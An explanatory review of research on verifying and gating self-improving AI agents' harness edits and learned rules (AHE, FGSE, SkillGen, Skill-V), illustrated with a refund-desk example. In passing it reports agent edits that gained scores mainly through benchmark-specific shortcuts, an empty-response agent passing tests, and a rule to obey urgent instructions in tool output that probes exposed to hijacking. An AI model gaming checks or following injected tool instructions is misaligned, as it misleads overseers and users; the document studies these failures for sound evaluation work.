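A second language model may be a poor verifier, especially if it is given little of the record. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a refund desk and used a 14-billion-parameter model to find faulty runs. Given only the customer's request and the final reply, the model flagged 33 of 100 correct runs as faulty. If 5% of real cases were faulty, only about 9% of its flags would be right, and a system that learned from them would mostly be fixing failures that never happened.

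The same model flagged none of the 100 correct runs when it was given every step and instructions to check each one. It also caught every skipped check and every wrong refund amount. But it missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi inserted into replies, and a smaller model with the same instructions flagged all 100 correct runs. A developer should therefore test a model judge on runs known to be correct before using its verdicts as evidence.

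Programs can miss failures too. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), the grader supplied with MedAgentBench accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A gate that relied on this grader would have rejected a useful rule requiring the check because no failure had been confirmed. Asking the agent to reproduce the problem carries a similar risk. When the code in the bug-report study contained only a faulty or partial fix, the instruction that permitted making no changes raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone from 77% to 94%.

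Some systems already build verification into learning. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) teaches coding agents from their own security mistakes and counts a vulnerability only when a security test detects it. Tayebati and colleagues require a second measurement to confirm a suspected failure before it can support a lasting rule. This check was justified because, during development, their model judges sometimes gave zero to runs that had only used the harness's own harmless tools.

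A shop may also want to limit large refunds before anyone has abused them. There is no past failure to point to, so a person should approve the rule openly as a precaution. Otherwise an agent could avoid the requirement to show a past failure by calling any needless rule preventive.

The kettle rule would pass this check despite its missing time limit, because the supervisor confirmed the original mistake. Rules with this kind of flaw are common. Tayebati and colleagues rejected 383 rules after rerunning past cases, and 211 of those had helped with the failure that prompted them but made the agent worse at something it had previously done well.

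## Agentic Harness Engineering: predicting what an edit will change

An agent can mistake the cause of a real failure, and an edit aimed at the wrong cause may repair nothing or break something else. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that requires an agent to record in advance, for every edit, what it thinks went wrong, which tasks the edit should repair and which it might break.

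Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) improves a coding agent by editing its harness while the model stays fixed. It divides the harness into seven kinds of file, including the prompt, the tools, long-term memory and middleware, which is code that runs between the agent's steps and can add warnings or block actions. The starting agent had only a command-line tool, so that the team could credit later gains to the edits and not to a well-designed start.

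### What each edit must state

After each round of tasks, a debugging agent reads the records of every run and reports why tasks failed. An editing agent then changes the harness and documents, for each edit, the evidence of failure, the inferred cause, the fix, the tasks the edit should repair and the tasks it might break.

One edit concerned path-tracing, a task in which the agent must produce an image file. In both runs, the agent rendered a correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The prompt already included advice against destroying finished work, so the editing agent concluded that the harness had to block the command itself, and it added a guard to the command-line tool. Once a final check succeeds, the guard blocks commands that would delete the files the check used. The record listed four tasks that this should repair, including path-tracing.

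The editing agent can write only to the harness files. It cannot change the verifier, the model's settings or the records of past runs, so it cannot raise the score by weakening the test.

### Edits that take effect before their test

Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current harness twice on each of 89 tasks.
2. Compare the tasks whose results changed with the predictions from the last round's edits, and revert the edits that failed.
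3. Diagnose the remaining failures.
4. Make new edits, each with its own predictions.

AHE therefore adds each edit to the harness provisionally and tests it one round later, whereas GRASP and PACE test a candidate before promoting it. A harmful edit stays in AHE's harness for a full round of 178 runs.

That did no damage in the experiment, because every run took place in a fresh sandbox and the system kept its best-scoring version. Provisional adoption is acceptable in similar settings, where a bad edit can only waste computing time, the results come quickly, and the operator can restore everything the edit changed. A shop could run such a loop on a simulated order system. With real customers, the agent would pay out refunds under the kettle rule for a whole round before anyone compared the predicted effects with the results. Even if the shop released only the finished version, it would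 need to test that version on cases the loop had not used.

Judging edits by named tasks can preserve a useful edit when the overall score falls. In the seventh round, the score fell from 75.8% to 73.0%. The editing agent kept the deletion guard, but found that the coding agent had been using an override to delete a working web page. It removed the override for finished files outside the temporary folder, and the next round scored 77.0%. A rule that reverted recent edits whenever the overall score fell might have removed the guard. However, the fall was only five runs out of 178 and the recovery only seven, so chance could explain some of both.

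### A large gain on one benchmark and a small one on another

Over ten rounds with GPT-5.4, AHE raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%, or 13 more successful runs out of 178. Codex, OpenAI's hand-built coding agent, scored 71.9%. The improved harness also raised the scores of models from three other families on the same tasks by 5.1 to 10.1 points.

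On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software-repair tasks, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, the equivalent of two tasks, though the new harness used 12% fewer tokens. AHE had not used these tasks to develop its edits, so these results are a better estimate of how the edits affect unfamiliar work.

The 77.0% is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues chose the best version by its score on the same 89 tasks that had guided the edits, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), three test runs of an unchanged agent on Terminal-Bench 2 differed by up to 5.6 points with one model and 5.9 with another. AHE's scores each average two runs, which reduces the noise but does not remove the upward bias from picking the best score.

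*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later re-tested AHE with three models on a corrected version of the benchmark, with less favourable results. When test results guided the edits, the average score rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. Without test results, it fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, while making five attempts and letting the model pick one reached 72.3%. Generalisation to held-out tasks was also limited. The re-test used half as many rounds, one run per task instead of two, and no initial research step, so it may understate what AHE can do. Five attempts also take about five times as much computation on every future task, while a good edit keeps working with little extra computation.

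Automatic harness editing can produce gains that carry over to tasks not used for training. *HarnessBank* (2026) used separate training and test tasks and a gate that verified each change. Test scores rose by between 9% and 15.4% in six domains, including Terminal-Bench 2, and each gain exceeded two standard errors. A seventh domain, with only 26 test tasks, showed an inconclusive gain of 5.1%.

### Predicted repairs and predicted regressions

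AHE's records can be used to measure how well an agent predicts the effects of its own edits. Suppose the support agent predicts that a new rule will repair four failed cases. In the next round, five failed cases succeed, including two of the four it predicted. Precision is the share of predicted repairs that happened, here 2/4 or 50%. Recall is the share of repaired cases that the agent had predicted, here 2/5 or 40%.

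Lin and colleagues calculated both measures for repairs and regressions over nine rounds.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would repair | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted repairs about five times as well as chance, but regressions only about twice as well. Of the 43 regressions it predicted, five happened, and it failed to predict another 40. A gate that retested only the tasks the agent had marked as at risk would therefore have missed 40 of the 45 regressions. The author of the kettle rule would probably make a similar omission, listing the refused damage claims it expects to fix but leaving out the claims made after ninety days. The choice of past successes to retest should therefore not depend on the agent's list of risks.

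The contrast between repairs and regressions is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Nine rounds of 89 tasks produced 45 regressions, a rate of 5.6%. This equals the chance precision, so the chance figures seem to assume random guesses across all 89 tasks. But only a task with a failed run can improve. The starting agent failed 54 of its 178 runs, so between 27 and 54 tasks could improve, and random guesses among those would have a precision of about 11% to 21%. The agent's precision of 33.7% is still roughly 1.6 to 3 times as high.

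Some of the regressions were also unforeseeable, because a task that the agent completes half the time can easily go from two successes to one without any edit. The low recall is therefore less of a failure of reasoning, but the agent's list of risks is still no more useful as a safeguard.

Other experiments confirm that edits based on a plausible diagnosis can make an agent worse. In a test reported in *Harness-R1* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash received full evidence of an agent's failures on household tasks and edited the agent's harness. The success rate fell from 41.6% to 35.4%, and 21 of the 39 valid edits lowered the success rate on their batch of tasks. The worst edit reduced one batch from seven successes in ten to none. It forced the agent's next action based on a guess about how far the task had progressed, so on tasks with two objects the agent put the first one down too early.

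Running checks on an edit detects harm much more reliably than predicting the edit's effects. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) describes a system that keeps checks from earlier work and applies them to new skill edits. An independent audit of 150 edits, chosen to include many that the system had rejected or repaired, found 38% of them harmful. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.85. This score isn't directly comparable with AHE's, because deciding whether an edit is harmful is easier than naming every task it will break.

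Forecasts can still help an agent write better edits. In *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026), a separate program predicts the result of each task before an edit runs. If the predicted score is below the current one, the editing agent gets one chance to revise its draft. The system tests the edit regardless of the forecast, and every five rounds it tries to improve the forecasting program using past errors.

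On 166 held-out coding tasks, agents developed with forecasts gained a median of 13.25 points over the starting agent, compared with 5.42 points for agents developed without them. Revising every draft with a forecast produced good agents faster than revising every draft without one, so the extra revision alone does not explain the benefit. The quality of each candidate was still measured by testing.

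### Why a correct prediction does not prove the cause

Suppose the support agent adds a step to look up the policy on damaged goods and correctly predicts that cases like the kettle will succeed. The new step also makes it reopen the order record, where it notices that it had misread the delivery date. Either the policy or the corrected date could explain why these cases now succeed, so the correct prediction does not show which one was responsible.

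Another difficulty is that AHE applies several edits at once. It added the deletion guard together with new prompt rules about leaving finished work alone, and predicted that both edits would fix the same four tasks. If those tasks improve, comparing the results with the predictions cannot show which edit was responsible.

The run records are more informative here. In both later runs of path-tracing, the agent again tried to delete its image, but the guard blocked the command, so the image was still there and passed the test. This is good evidence for the stated cause because the fix acted at the point where the earlier runs went wrong.

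An edit can also help with tasks that the editing agent did not predict. After the first round, the agent added eight general rules to the prompt, including one to check work against the task's real requirements before finishing. It named 14 tasks that it expected the rules to repair. A database-recovery task not on that list went from one success in two runs to two successes in every later round. The failed run had checked only the number of rows, while the later run also compared their contents. Counting only the named repairs would leave out this improvement.

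In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) developed a fairer test of whether a diagnosis guides an edit. If it does, edits should repair the failure shown to the editing agent more often than the agent's other failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine allows this comparison because it often picks the failure at random. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with the 16.4 expected if the choice of failure made no difference.

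A typical edit in the main run on software-repair tasks fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Rong He simulated that run with edits whose average effect was zero. Selecting among good and bad edits was enough to produce a median best score of 51%, close to the real system's 50%. A score can therefore rise even if the diagnoses contribute nothing, though this does not prove that the diagnoses were useless, since an edit may help many failures equally.

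Studies of prompt editing support the same conclusion. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that revising prompts from written feedback often improves performance, but not for the reason usually given. According to Rong He, the paper's experiments showed that deliberately wrong feedback worked about as well.

Feedback did guide edits in one of Rong He's own experiments, where a small model revised its instructions after seeing a failed question and the correct answer. With the revised instructions, the model answered that question correctly in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But its average score across all questions fell by 19 points. Many revisions dropped or changed a line that kept answers short and in the required format, so the model failed questions it had previously answered correctly.

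The written diagnoses could also be wrong. In another version, the researcher planted a bad rule telling the model to write counts in words, so the verifier rejected "five" where it expected "5". In six of 12 cases, the diagnosis attributed the failure to the model not following the rule, although it had. None of the 12 revisions removed the problem.

A more direct way to test a suspected cause is to switch it off and run the tasks again. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, used this approach to divide a gain into three parts:

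- overfitting, measured by the drop when they disable shortcuts specific to the benchmark
- extra computation, measured by giving the original agent the same computing budget as the new one
- the remainder, which is the most that could reflect a generally better harness.

The method was applied to AHE with Claude Opus 4.8. On a mathematics benchmark, AHE gained 48.6 points, all of which came from shortcuts. One shortcut that recurred on this benchmark was exploiting an answer option that was often correct. On a test of creativity, extra computation accounted for 75% of the gain. AHE made no gain on software repair. Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and editing system with significant gains, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

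An edit that exploits a shortcut can fix every task it was predicted to fix, so AHE's comparison of predictions with results would confirm it. A stronger test needs a prediction that would be wrong if the real cause were something other than the stated one, such as where the edit should make no difference, or what should happen when a recorded case is rerun with only the suspected cause changed.

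### Testing the components separately

Lin and colleagues also tried to find the source of AHE's gain. They took four components from the finished harness and added each separately to the starting agent.

| Version | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| Memory only | 75.3% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| Tools only | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
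| Middleware only | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| Prompt only | 67.4% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| Full AHE | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

This is a better test of cause than a prediction because each version differs from the starting agent in only one component. Memory, tools and middleware each raised the overall score, while the evolved prompt lowered it by 2.3 points. The prompt might still be useful in the finished harness, since some of its rules rely on the other components. Removing only the prompt from full AHE would test that. The loss is only four runs out of 178, which is too few to show that the prompt does harm.

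The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but full AHE gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to interactions, meaning that each component's effect depends on which others are present. Several components prompt the agent to recheck its work before finishing, so together they can use up its time on redundant checks.

The paper's figures only partly support this. Full AHE also contains the prompt, and including the prompt's loss reduces the expected gain to 8.8 points, which exceeds the actual gain by only about three runs. On the hard tasks, memory alone beat the full harness by ten points, but the other three components each scored below the starting agent. Adding the four separate effects, without assuming any interaction, predicts about 52% on these tasks, close to the observed 53.3%.

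The evidence is clearer on the medium tasks, where the separate gains add up to 18.1 points but the full harness gained 10.0. Overlap could explain the gap, because two components that fix the same task add only one success between them.

For two changes, A and B, the interaction is

score with both − score with A − score with B + score with neither.

Suppose the support agent scores 70% with neither of two rules, 74% with only a rule to look up the damage policy, 73% with only a rule to send damage claims to a supervisor, and 75% with both. The interaction is 75 − 74 − 73 + 70 = −2 points. The supervisor rule adds three points by itself but only one after the shop has adopted the policy rule, and it takes up a supervisor's time. A gate should therefore test each new rule on the current agent, and a developer should occasionally remove old rules one at a time to see whether they still help.

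### SkillGen: comparing runs with and without a skill

*SkillGen* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a change by testing one skill at a time. It compares the agent's results on the same tasks with and without the skill.

The system groups an agent's failures and successes. For each failure, it finds the most similar success on the same type of task and looks for something the agent did only in the successful run. A model writes a skill from these contrasts and revises it over up to eight rounds. In each round, the system runs the skill on separate verification tasks and, like GRASP, subtracts regressions from repairs to calculate the net gain.

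SkillGen selects the skill version with the largest net gain and activates it only if that gain is at least two tasks and at least 5% of the verification tasks. Otherwise, the agent runs without a skill. Unlike AHE, SkillGen completes this test before adoption.

The gate's comparison shows whether a skill as a whole changes the results but, as in GRASP, does not test the diagnosis behind it. That result is enough to decide whether to keep the skill for similar tasks, but it gives less guidance about what will happen on different ones.

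Ma and colleagues tested the finished skills on held-out tasks in 80 combinations of model and task set. Accuracy rose in 50, stayed the same in 25 and fell in five. Each of the eight models gained between 3.3 and 10.1 points on average. Some of the 25 were unchanged because the gate rejected the skill, which the paper counts as no change. One rejected skill would have lowered a small model's score on programming problems from 25.3% to 16.0%.

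Choosing the best version mattered because later revisions were often worse. After eight rounds, the newest version averaged 3.1 points below the agent without a skill, while the best version so far averaged 8.1 points above it. These scores come from the tasks used to choose the best version, so they probably overstate its advantage.

Some harmful skills passed the gate. On unfamiliar household tasks, one accepted skill fixed 51 of a model's failures but caused 57 new ones. The difference is small enough that the skill may have had no real effect on average. On a chemistry task, another accepted skill fixed three failures but caused ten new ones, and accuracy fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. Ma and colleagues say such skills overgeneralise from the verification tasks.

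The small size of the chemistry test probably contributed. SkillGen had 30 chemistry tasks for building the skill and normally reserves 30% of them, about nine, for verification. A net gain of two was enough to pass, and the system could choose from up to eight versions, so one could pass by chance.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) applies a stricter standard to skills for software work. It tests an agent on ten requirements for each skill, with and without the skill from the same starting state, and calculates the ten differences in score. A statistical test then randomly reverses the signs of these differences to find how often a skill with no effect would produce an average at least as large. The benchmark classifies a skill as helpful or harmful only if this would happen less than 5% of the time, and otherwise as ineffective.

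## FGSE: testing where a learned rule should not apply

A rule can work on every task like the one it came from and still do harm on tasks that only look similar. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method of testing for this harm called falsification-gated self-evolution (FGSE). FGSE tries a rule on tasks chosen to make it go wrong before the rule enters the agent's memory.

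Suppose a customer returns a jacket, and the support agent closes the case without paying the refund. The agent then learns to refund the price whenever a customer returns an item. This rule is right for the jacket but wrong when a customer exchanges shoes for a larger size, because the shop would send the new shoes and also refund the old ones.

### A lesson in four parts

FGSE rewrites each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts. The refund rule would look like this:

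| Part | What it specifies | In the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | When the rule applies | The customer is returning an item |
| Behaviour change | What the agent does differently | Refund the price before closing the case |
| Expected effect | The visible result of following the rule | The order record shows the refund |
| Verifier | How to score the finished task | A program compares the order record with the shop's policy |

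The last two parts can conflict. In the shoe exchange, the refund appears in the order record, so the rule had its expected effect, but the verifier scores the task as a failure.

A small language model or a matching program scores the precondition from 0 to 1 for the current situation, and the rule becomes active at 0.5 or above. A model's reading of the conversation may therefore determine when a rule applies, even if only programs check the results.

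### Three sets of test tasks

FGSE applies the rule temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on 40 tasks. Eight are target tasks, which fit the precondition but differ in other ways from the case that suggested the rule. Another 16 are tasks the agent already solves. The remaining 16 are falsification probes, which come in four kinds:

- boundary cases, such as a customer returning one item from a set of two
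- cases that resemble the intended ones but violate the precondition, such as a customer who only asks how returns work
- similar tasks that the agent has already solved, such as a warranty repair for which the customer sent the item in
- decoys that look like target tasks but need a different response, such as the shoe exchange.

The probes come from past tasks, variations on the original case, and new tasks written by a language model. FGSE discards any that the verifier cannot score consistently. With about eight probes per rule, Tang and colleagues exposed roughly twice as many harmful rules when they chose probes to suit the rule as when they picked them at random. Using only boundary cases or only solved tasks worked less well than the mixture.

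Let Δ be a task's score with the rule minus its score without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSE calculates three measures:

- G, the target gain, is the average Δ on the target tasks.
- P, the falsification rate, is the share of falsification probes on which the score falls or the expected effect is missing.
- D, the regression damage, is the average fall in score on the solved tasks, with any rise counted as zero.

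It promotes the rule only if

G ≥ 0.03, P ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01.

Because D does not count rises, an improvement on one task cannot offset a decline on another, as it can under GRASP's regression budget. When defining P, a developer must word the expected effect so that it applies only when the precondition holds. Otherwise FGSE would count correct inaction as a failure, such as when no refund appears on an exchange.

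The test sets are also so small that a single result can decide whether a threshold is met. If each task is run once and marked pass or fail, one failure among the 16 probes or one broken task among the 16 solved ones is 6.25%, which is over the limit for either. But one extra success among the eight target tasks is a gain of 12.5 points, four times the minimum. If each of those tasks were a coin toss for both versions of the agent, a useless rule would show a net gain of at least one success 40% of the time. FGSE reduces this noise by giving both versions the same random seeds where the software allows it.

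### Promoting, narrowing or rejecting a rule

A rule that helps on the target tasks but fails the other tests gets one chance at a narrower precondition. Here are invented results for the refund rule:

| Version | Extra target successes | Falsification failures | Solved tasks broken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund every return | 3 of 8 | 3 of 16 | 1 of 16 | Narrow |
| Refund a return if the customer wants the money back | 2 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | Promote |
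| Refund every return, where the agent cannot tell what the customer wants | 3 of 8 | 3 of 16 | 1 of 16 | Reject |

The first version fails on exchanges, which the agent can recognise by asking whether the customer wants a replacement. The narrower rule avoids these failures and loses only a little of the gain. In the third row, the shop's software shows the agent only that an item is coming back. The agent has no way to tell exchanges from other returns, so narrowing the rule cannot prevent the failures.

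FGSE decides whether to try narrowing the rule by finding the best available new condition and adding two error rates: the share of harmless tasks the condition would exclude and the share of failed tasks it would still include. If the total is low, FGSE tries the narrowing. It then builds new probes for the narrower rule, because the system had seen the three failed exchanges when it wrote the exception.

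One rule that Tang and colleagues narrowed came from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The rule was to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It failed on three of 16 falsification probes, in which the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a changed reminder. The narrower version applied only when exactly one event matched and the user explicitly asked to change its time. The target gain fell from 10.4 to 7.6 points, but the rule no longer failed any probes.

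One rejected rule was to follow urgent instructions that appeared in a tool's output. Following them helped on some target tasks, but five of the 16 probes contained misleading instructions or attempts to hijack the agent. The two error rates for the best narrower condition for applying the rule added up to 0.31, compared with 0.07 for the calendar rule.

*Learning When Skills Work* (2026) looks for a rule's limits at an earlier stage. It compares two runs of the same task, extracts a useful difference in behaviour, and has a model infer the condition under which that behaviour applies. The condition may use only information available before the agent decides. The shop would need the same restriction, since a rule that depends on what the customer wanted is useless if the agent learns that only after paying.

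### What the probes caught

In one run, FGSE promoted 104 of 380 candidate rules. The promoted rules had an average target gain of 10.8 points and failed 1.3% of their falsification probes. Another 101 candidates had enough target gain to pass a gate that tested only whether a rule helped on similar tasks, but they failed 22.8% of their probes and FGSE rejected them.

The 1.3% is hard to reconcile with the default settings, under which a rule must pass all 16 of its probes to be promoted. Some rules must have been tested on more probes or had their results averaged over several runs.

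Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. In the table, a harmful promotion is a promoted rule that lowered scores on held-out tasks.

| Version | AppWorld score | Harmful promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| No falsification probes | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| No target tasks | 74.9% | 8.2% |
| No solved tasks | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing | 75.4% | 4.4% |
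| Lessons stored as free text | 72.9% | 11.3% |
| A language model's judgment replaces executable checks | 74.1% | 9.4% |

Removing the falsification probes nearly tripled the rate of harmful promotions, even though the gate still tested target tasks and solved tasks. Removing narrowing increased harmful promotions only slightly but lowered the AppWorld score by 3.4 points, probably because the gate then rejected useful rules that narrowing could have repaired.

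Replacing the executable checks with a language model's judgment was almost as damaging as removing the probes. Harmful promotions rose to 9.4%, and the score on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, fell from 39.8% to 36.7%. A shop with no program to check refunds should therefore not expect the 3.6% rate.

These comparisons are better evidence for the gate than the paper's main results, which compare FGSE with systems built on different models. On WebArena, for example, FGSE with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 39.8% and a plain GPT-4 agent scored 14.4%, but much of that gap could come from the models. With GPT-4o, FGSE scored 39.2%, only 2.5 points above the best competing system on the same model. Its lead was larger on AppWorld, where FGSE with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 78.8% and the best competing system scored 68.2%.

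### How common over-broad rules are

Lessons drawn only from successes seem especially likely to be applied too broadly. *When Not to Imitate* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that resembled past successes but needed a different tool. It measured how strongly a model preferred a wrong tool over the right one, or over using none, just before it chose. This preference was 7.3 without stored skills and 10.7 with two skills drawn from past successes. It fell to 2.3 when the skills also stated their limits, such as warning signs and actions to avoid. Adding neutral text or more procedural text of the same length also lowered the preference, to 6.6 and 5.1 respectively, so part of the improvement came from the longer prompt.

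Weaker models may be more vulnerable. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents could find only general-purpose skills, none written for their tasks. Claude still scored three points higher than it did without skills, while Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower.

Other evidence suggests that most harm has causes other than misjudging where a skill applies. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected 125 cases in which an agent failed with one skill but succeeded on the same task with no skill or a similar one. Only two failures came from a skill whose description misled the agent about where it applied. In 82, a relevant skill led the agent to get a required element wrong or leave it out. For example, one agent had to report net exports as a percentage of GDP but gave a plain ratio, which was 100 times too small.

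The researchers chose skills that closely matched the tasks, and the agent could ignore a skill that seemed irrelevant, so their sample probably understates misuse outside a skill's scope. Still, a developer who writes only decoys would miss the more common problem, so the target tasks should also vary in their detailed requirements. For the refund rule, they might include a customer who paid partly with a gift card and one who is owed the price but not the postage.

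### What 16 clean probes can show

Suppose the narrowed refund rule passes all 16 falsification probes. Its true failure rate on such cases could still be well above the 5% limit. If that rate is p and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets out for small medical trials:

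upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 16 clean probes, the limit is 17.1%. A rule that fails on 10% of such cases would pass all 16 probes, and therefore this part of the gate, 18.5% of the time. The next table gives the number of clean probes needed to reduce the limit.

| Highest failure rate to be ruled out | Clean probes needed |
|---|---|
| 17.1% | 16 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the developer allows one failure, supporting a 5% limit on the failure rate takes 93 probes. If no probe fails, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of probes. Drug safety specialists use the same approximation for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may still have a side effect that did not appear in a trial.

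These rates apply to the kind of case in the probes, which FGSE makes difficult on purpose. If 5% of the shop's conversations were such look-alikes, a 17% failure rate on them would affect fewer than 1% of all conversations, but that would still be about 85 errors a month at 10,000 conversations a month. As with GRASP's probe, even 299 clean results provide no evidence about kinds of case that the probes leave out.

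Tang and colleagues prove a theorem about a stricter gate than the default one. It guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that every rule the stricter gate promotes meets all three limits on the full range of cases from which its probes were drawn. To allow for the uncertainty of small samples, this gate compares the limits with a cautiously low estimate of the gain and cautiously high estimates of the failure rate and damage. The default gate uses the observed averages.

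With the default number of tasks, the stricter gate could never promote anything, so the experimental results come without this guarantee. At 95% confidence, the gate's formula subtracts more than 2.4 from the observed target gain, which cannot exceed 1. With the permitted risk of error split equally among the three measures, even a single candidate would need 182 clean falsification probes and more than 1,100 solved tasks with no damage. These numbers are so large partly because the theorem's formulas are more conservative than the exact calculation above.

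The theorem also requires new probes for the final decision, and its guarantee weakens if live cases differ from the probes. In the worst case, a 10% difference between the two distributions raises a certified failure rate from 5% to 15%.

### When the verifier is wrong

All these calculations treat the verifier's answer as correct. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In most of these errors, the agent had completed the task but the checker had rejected the result. In the others, the task was impossible or the test environment was broken. On WebArena, which FGSE used, the agent had actually succeeded in five of the 23 recorded failures.

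Such errors matter more when a gate allows no failures. If a checker wrongly reported a failure on 2% of probes at random, a perfect rule would appear to fail at least one of its 16 probes 28% of the time.

False successes carry the opposite risk. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation that FGSE also used. Some of the requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the checker counted doing nothing as a correct refusal. On a benchmark like this, a learned rule that made an agent give up sooner could look like an improvement.

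Before relying on the verifier, a developer can test it with two simple agents. An agent that does nothing should fail every task that requires an action, and one that follows a known correct solution should always pass.

### Monitoring a rule after promotion

Even a good test leaves rare failures to be found in use. FGSE stores each promoted rule with its probes and their results, and keeps a running violation score for it. Whenever the rule is active, V is 1 if the expected effect is missing or the task's score is too low, and 0 otherwise. The violation score u then becomes

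r × (old u) + (1 − r) × V,

where r, a number below 1, sets how long past violations count. At a score above 0.10, FGSE stops retrieving the rule but keeps its record for inspection.

With r at 0.95, for example, one violation raises a clean rule's score to 0.05, and ten clean uses then lower it to 0.03. Three violations in a row raise a clean rule's score to 0.14, which is high enough to remove the rule. Tang and colleagues found that promoted rules violated their expected effects in 3.1% of later uses with monitoring and 10.6% without it.

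This score works well for finding rules that have stopped working, but it would rarely remove a rule that fails once in 100 uses, because each violation's effect on the score fades before the next one. If that one failure were a £5,000 refund, the shop would want to suspend the rule immediately. The shop could add a separate trigger for any single loss above a set amount.

Monitoring also needs a verifier that works on live tasks. The shop may not learn that it paid a refund on an exchange until someone reconciles the accounts weeks later, and the violation score would stay at zero until then. A rule's score can also rise because of another rule's mistake, since FGSE may use up to five rules at once and counts a poor result against every active rule.

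*SkillBrew* (2026) describes a more direct way to find which rule is responsible. The method reruns the same task with one stored skill removed and everything else unchanged. A model then compares the cases where the skill helped with those where it hurt, and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete the skill. This requires extra runs, so the shop might reserve it for rules whose violation scores are rising.

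### Skill-V: revising stored skills

FGSE narrows a rule before promotion, but afterwards it can only remove the rule. By contrast, the system in *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps adjusting the limits of skills already in use. Each skill has a fixed purpose, a procedure, a version history and a set of checkable criteria, such as required steps, forbidden actions and conditions for finishing. A program applies these criteria to the agent's recorded actions and observations, not its written reasoning, so an action that the agent planned but never took does not count.

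Skill-V compares the criteria with the outcome of each task. The criteria may be too loose if a run meets them but the task fails, or too strict if a run breaks them but the task succeeds. FGSE's monitoring checks only for failures, so it does not cover the second case.

Both kinds of disagreement occurred on the household tasks of ALFWorld. One skill was meant to make the agent track how many objects it still needed, but its criteria accepted a run that collected only one of two. The revised version counted distinct objects. Another skill treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck, although a successful run had contained such a pair. The revised version required three, which was an improvement, but its criteria still disagreed with the outcome in a third of the recorded cases.

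Before accepting a revision, Skill-V applies the old and new criteria to the same stored runs. Compared with the old criteria, the new ones must not disagree with the outcomes more often, reject a larger share of successful runs, or do worse on a measure that gives successes and failures equal weight. This check takes little work because the agent does not repeat any task, but it only measures how well the criteria predict past outcomes. A revision can also change the skill's procedure, and the stored runs cannot show how the agent would have behaved under the new one.

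Without this check, Skill-V accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one of the three measures worse, and the agent completed 75.0% of ALFWorld tasks. With the check, it accepted ten revisions and the agent completed 95.3%. The researchers were also training the model's weights during these experiments, so differences in training may explain some of the 20-point gap. A separate comparison avoids this problem by using the same trained model throughout. That model completed 78.6% of tasks with no skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one.

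Checking whether a skill applies to the current task also mattered. When the agent received the skills whose text best matched the task, it completed 71.9% of tasks. Adding the programmed conditions raised this to 89.1%, and adding a language model that screened out clearly unsuitable skills raised it to 95.3%. The model classified 29.6% of the retrieved skills as clearly unsuitable. Similar wording was therefore a poor guide to whether a skill applied. For example, a refund rule may share wording with a request to exchange shoes but not apply to it.

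Skill-V is less strict than FGSE about new skills. It writes them from failed runs and lets the agent use them immediately, before they have any checkable criteria. Like AHE's provisional edits, this suits a simulation better than a live shop. Skill-V also cannot delete a skill, so if a skill's whole strategy is wrong, the system can only keep restricting when the skill applies.

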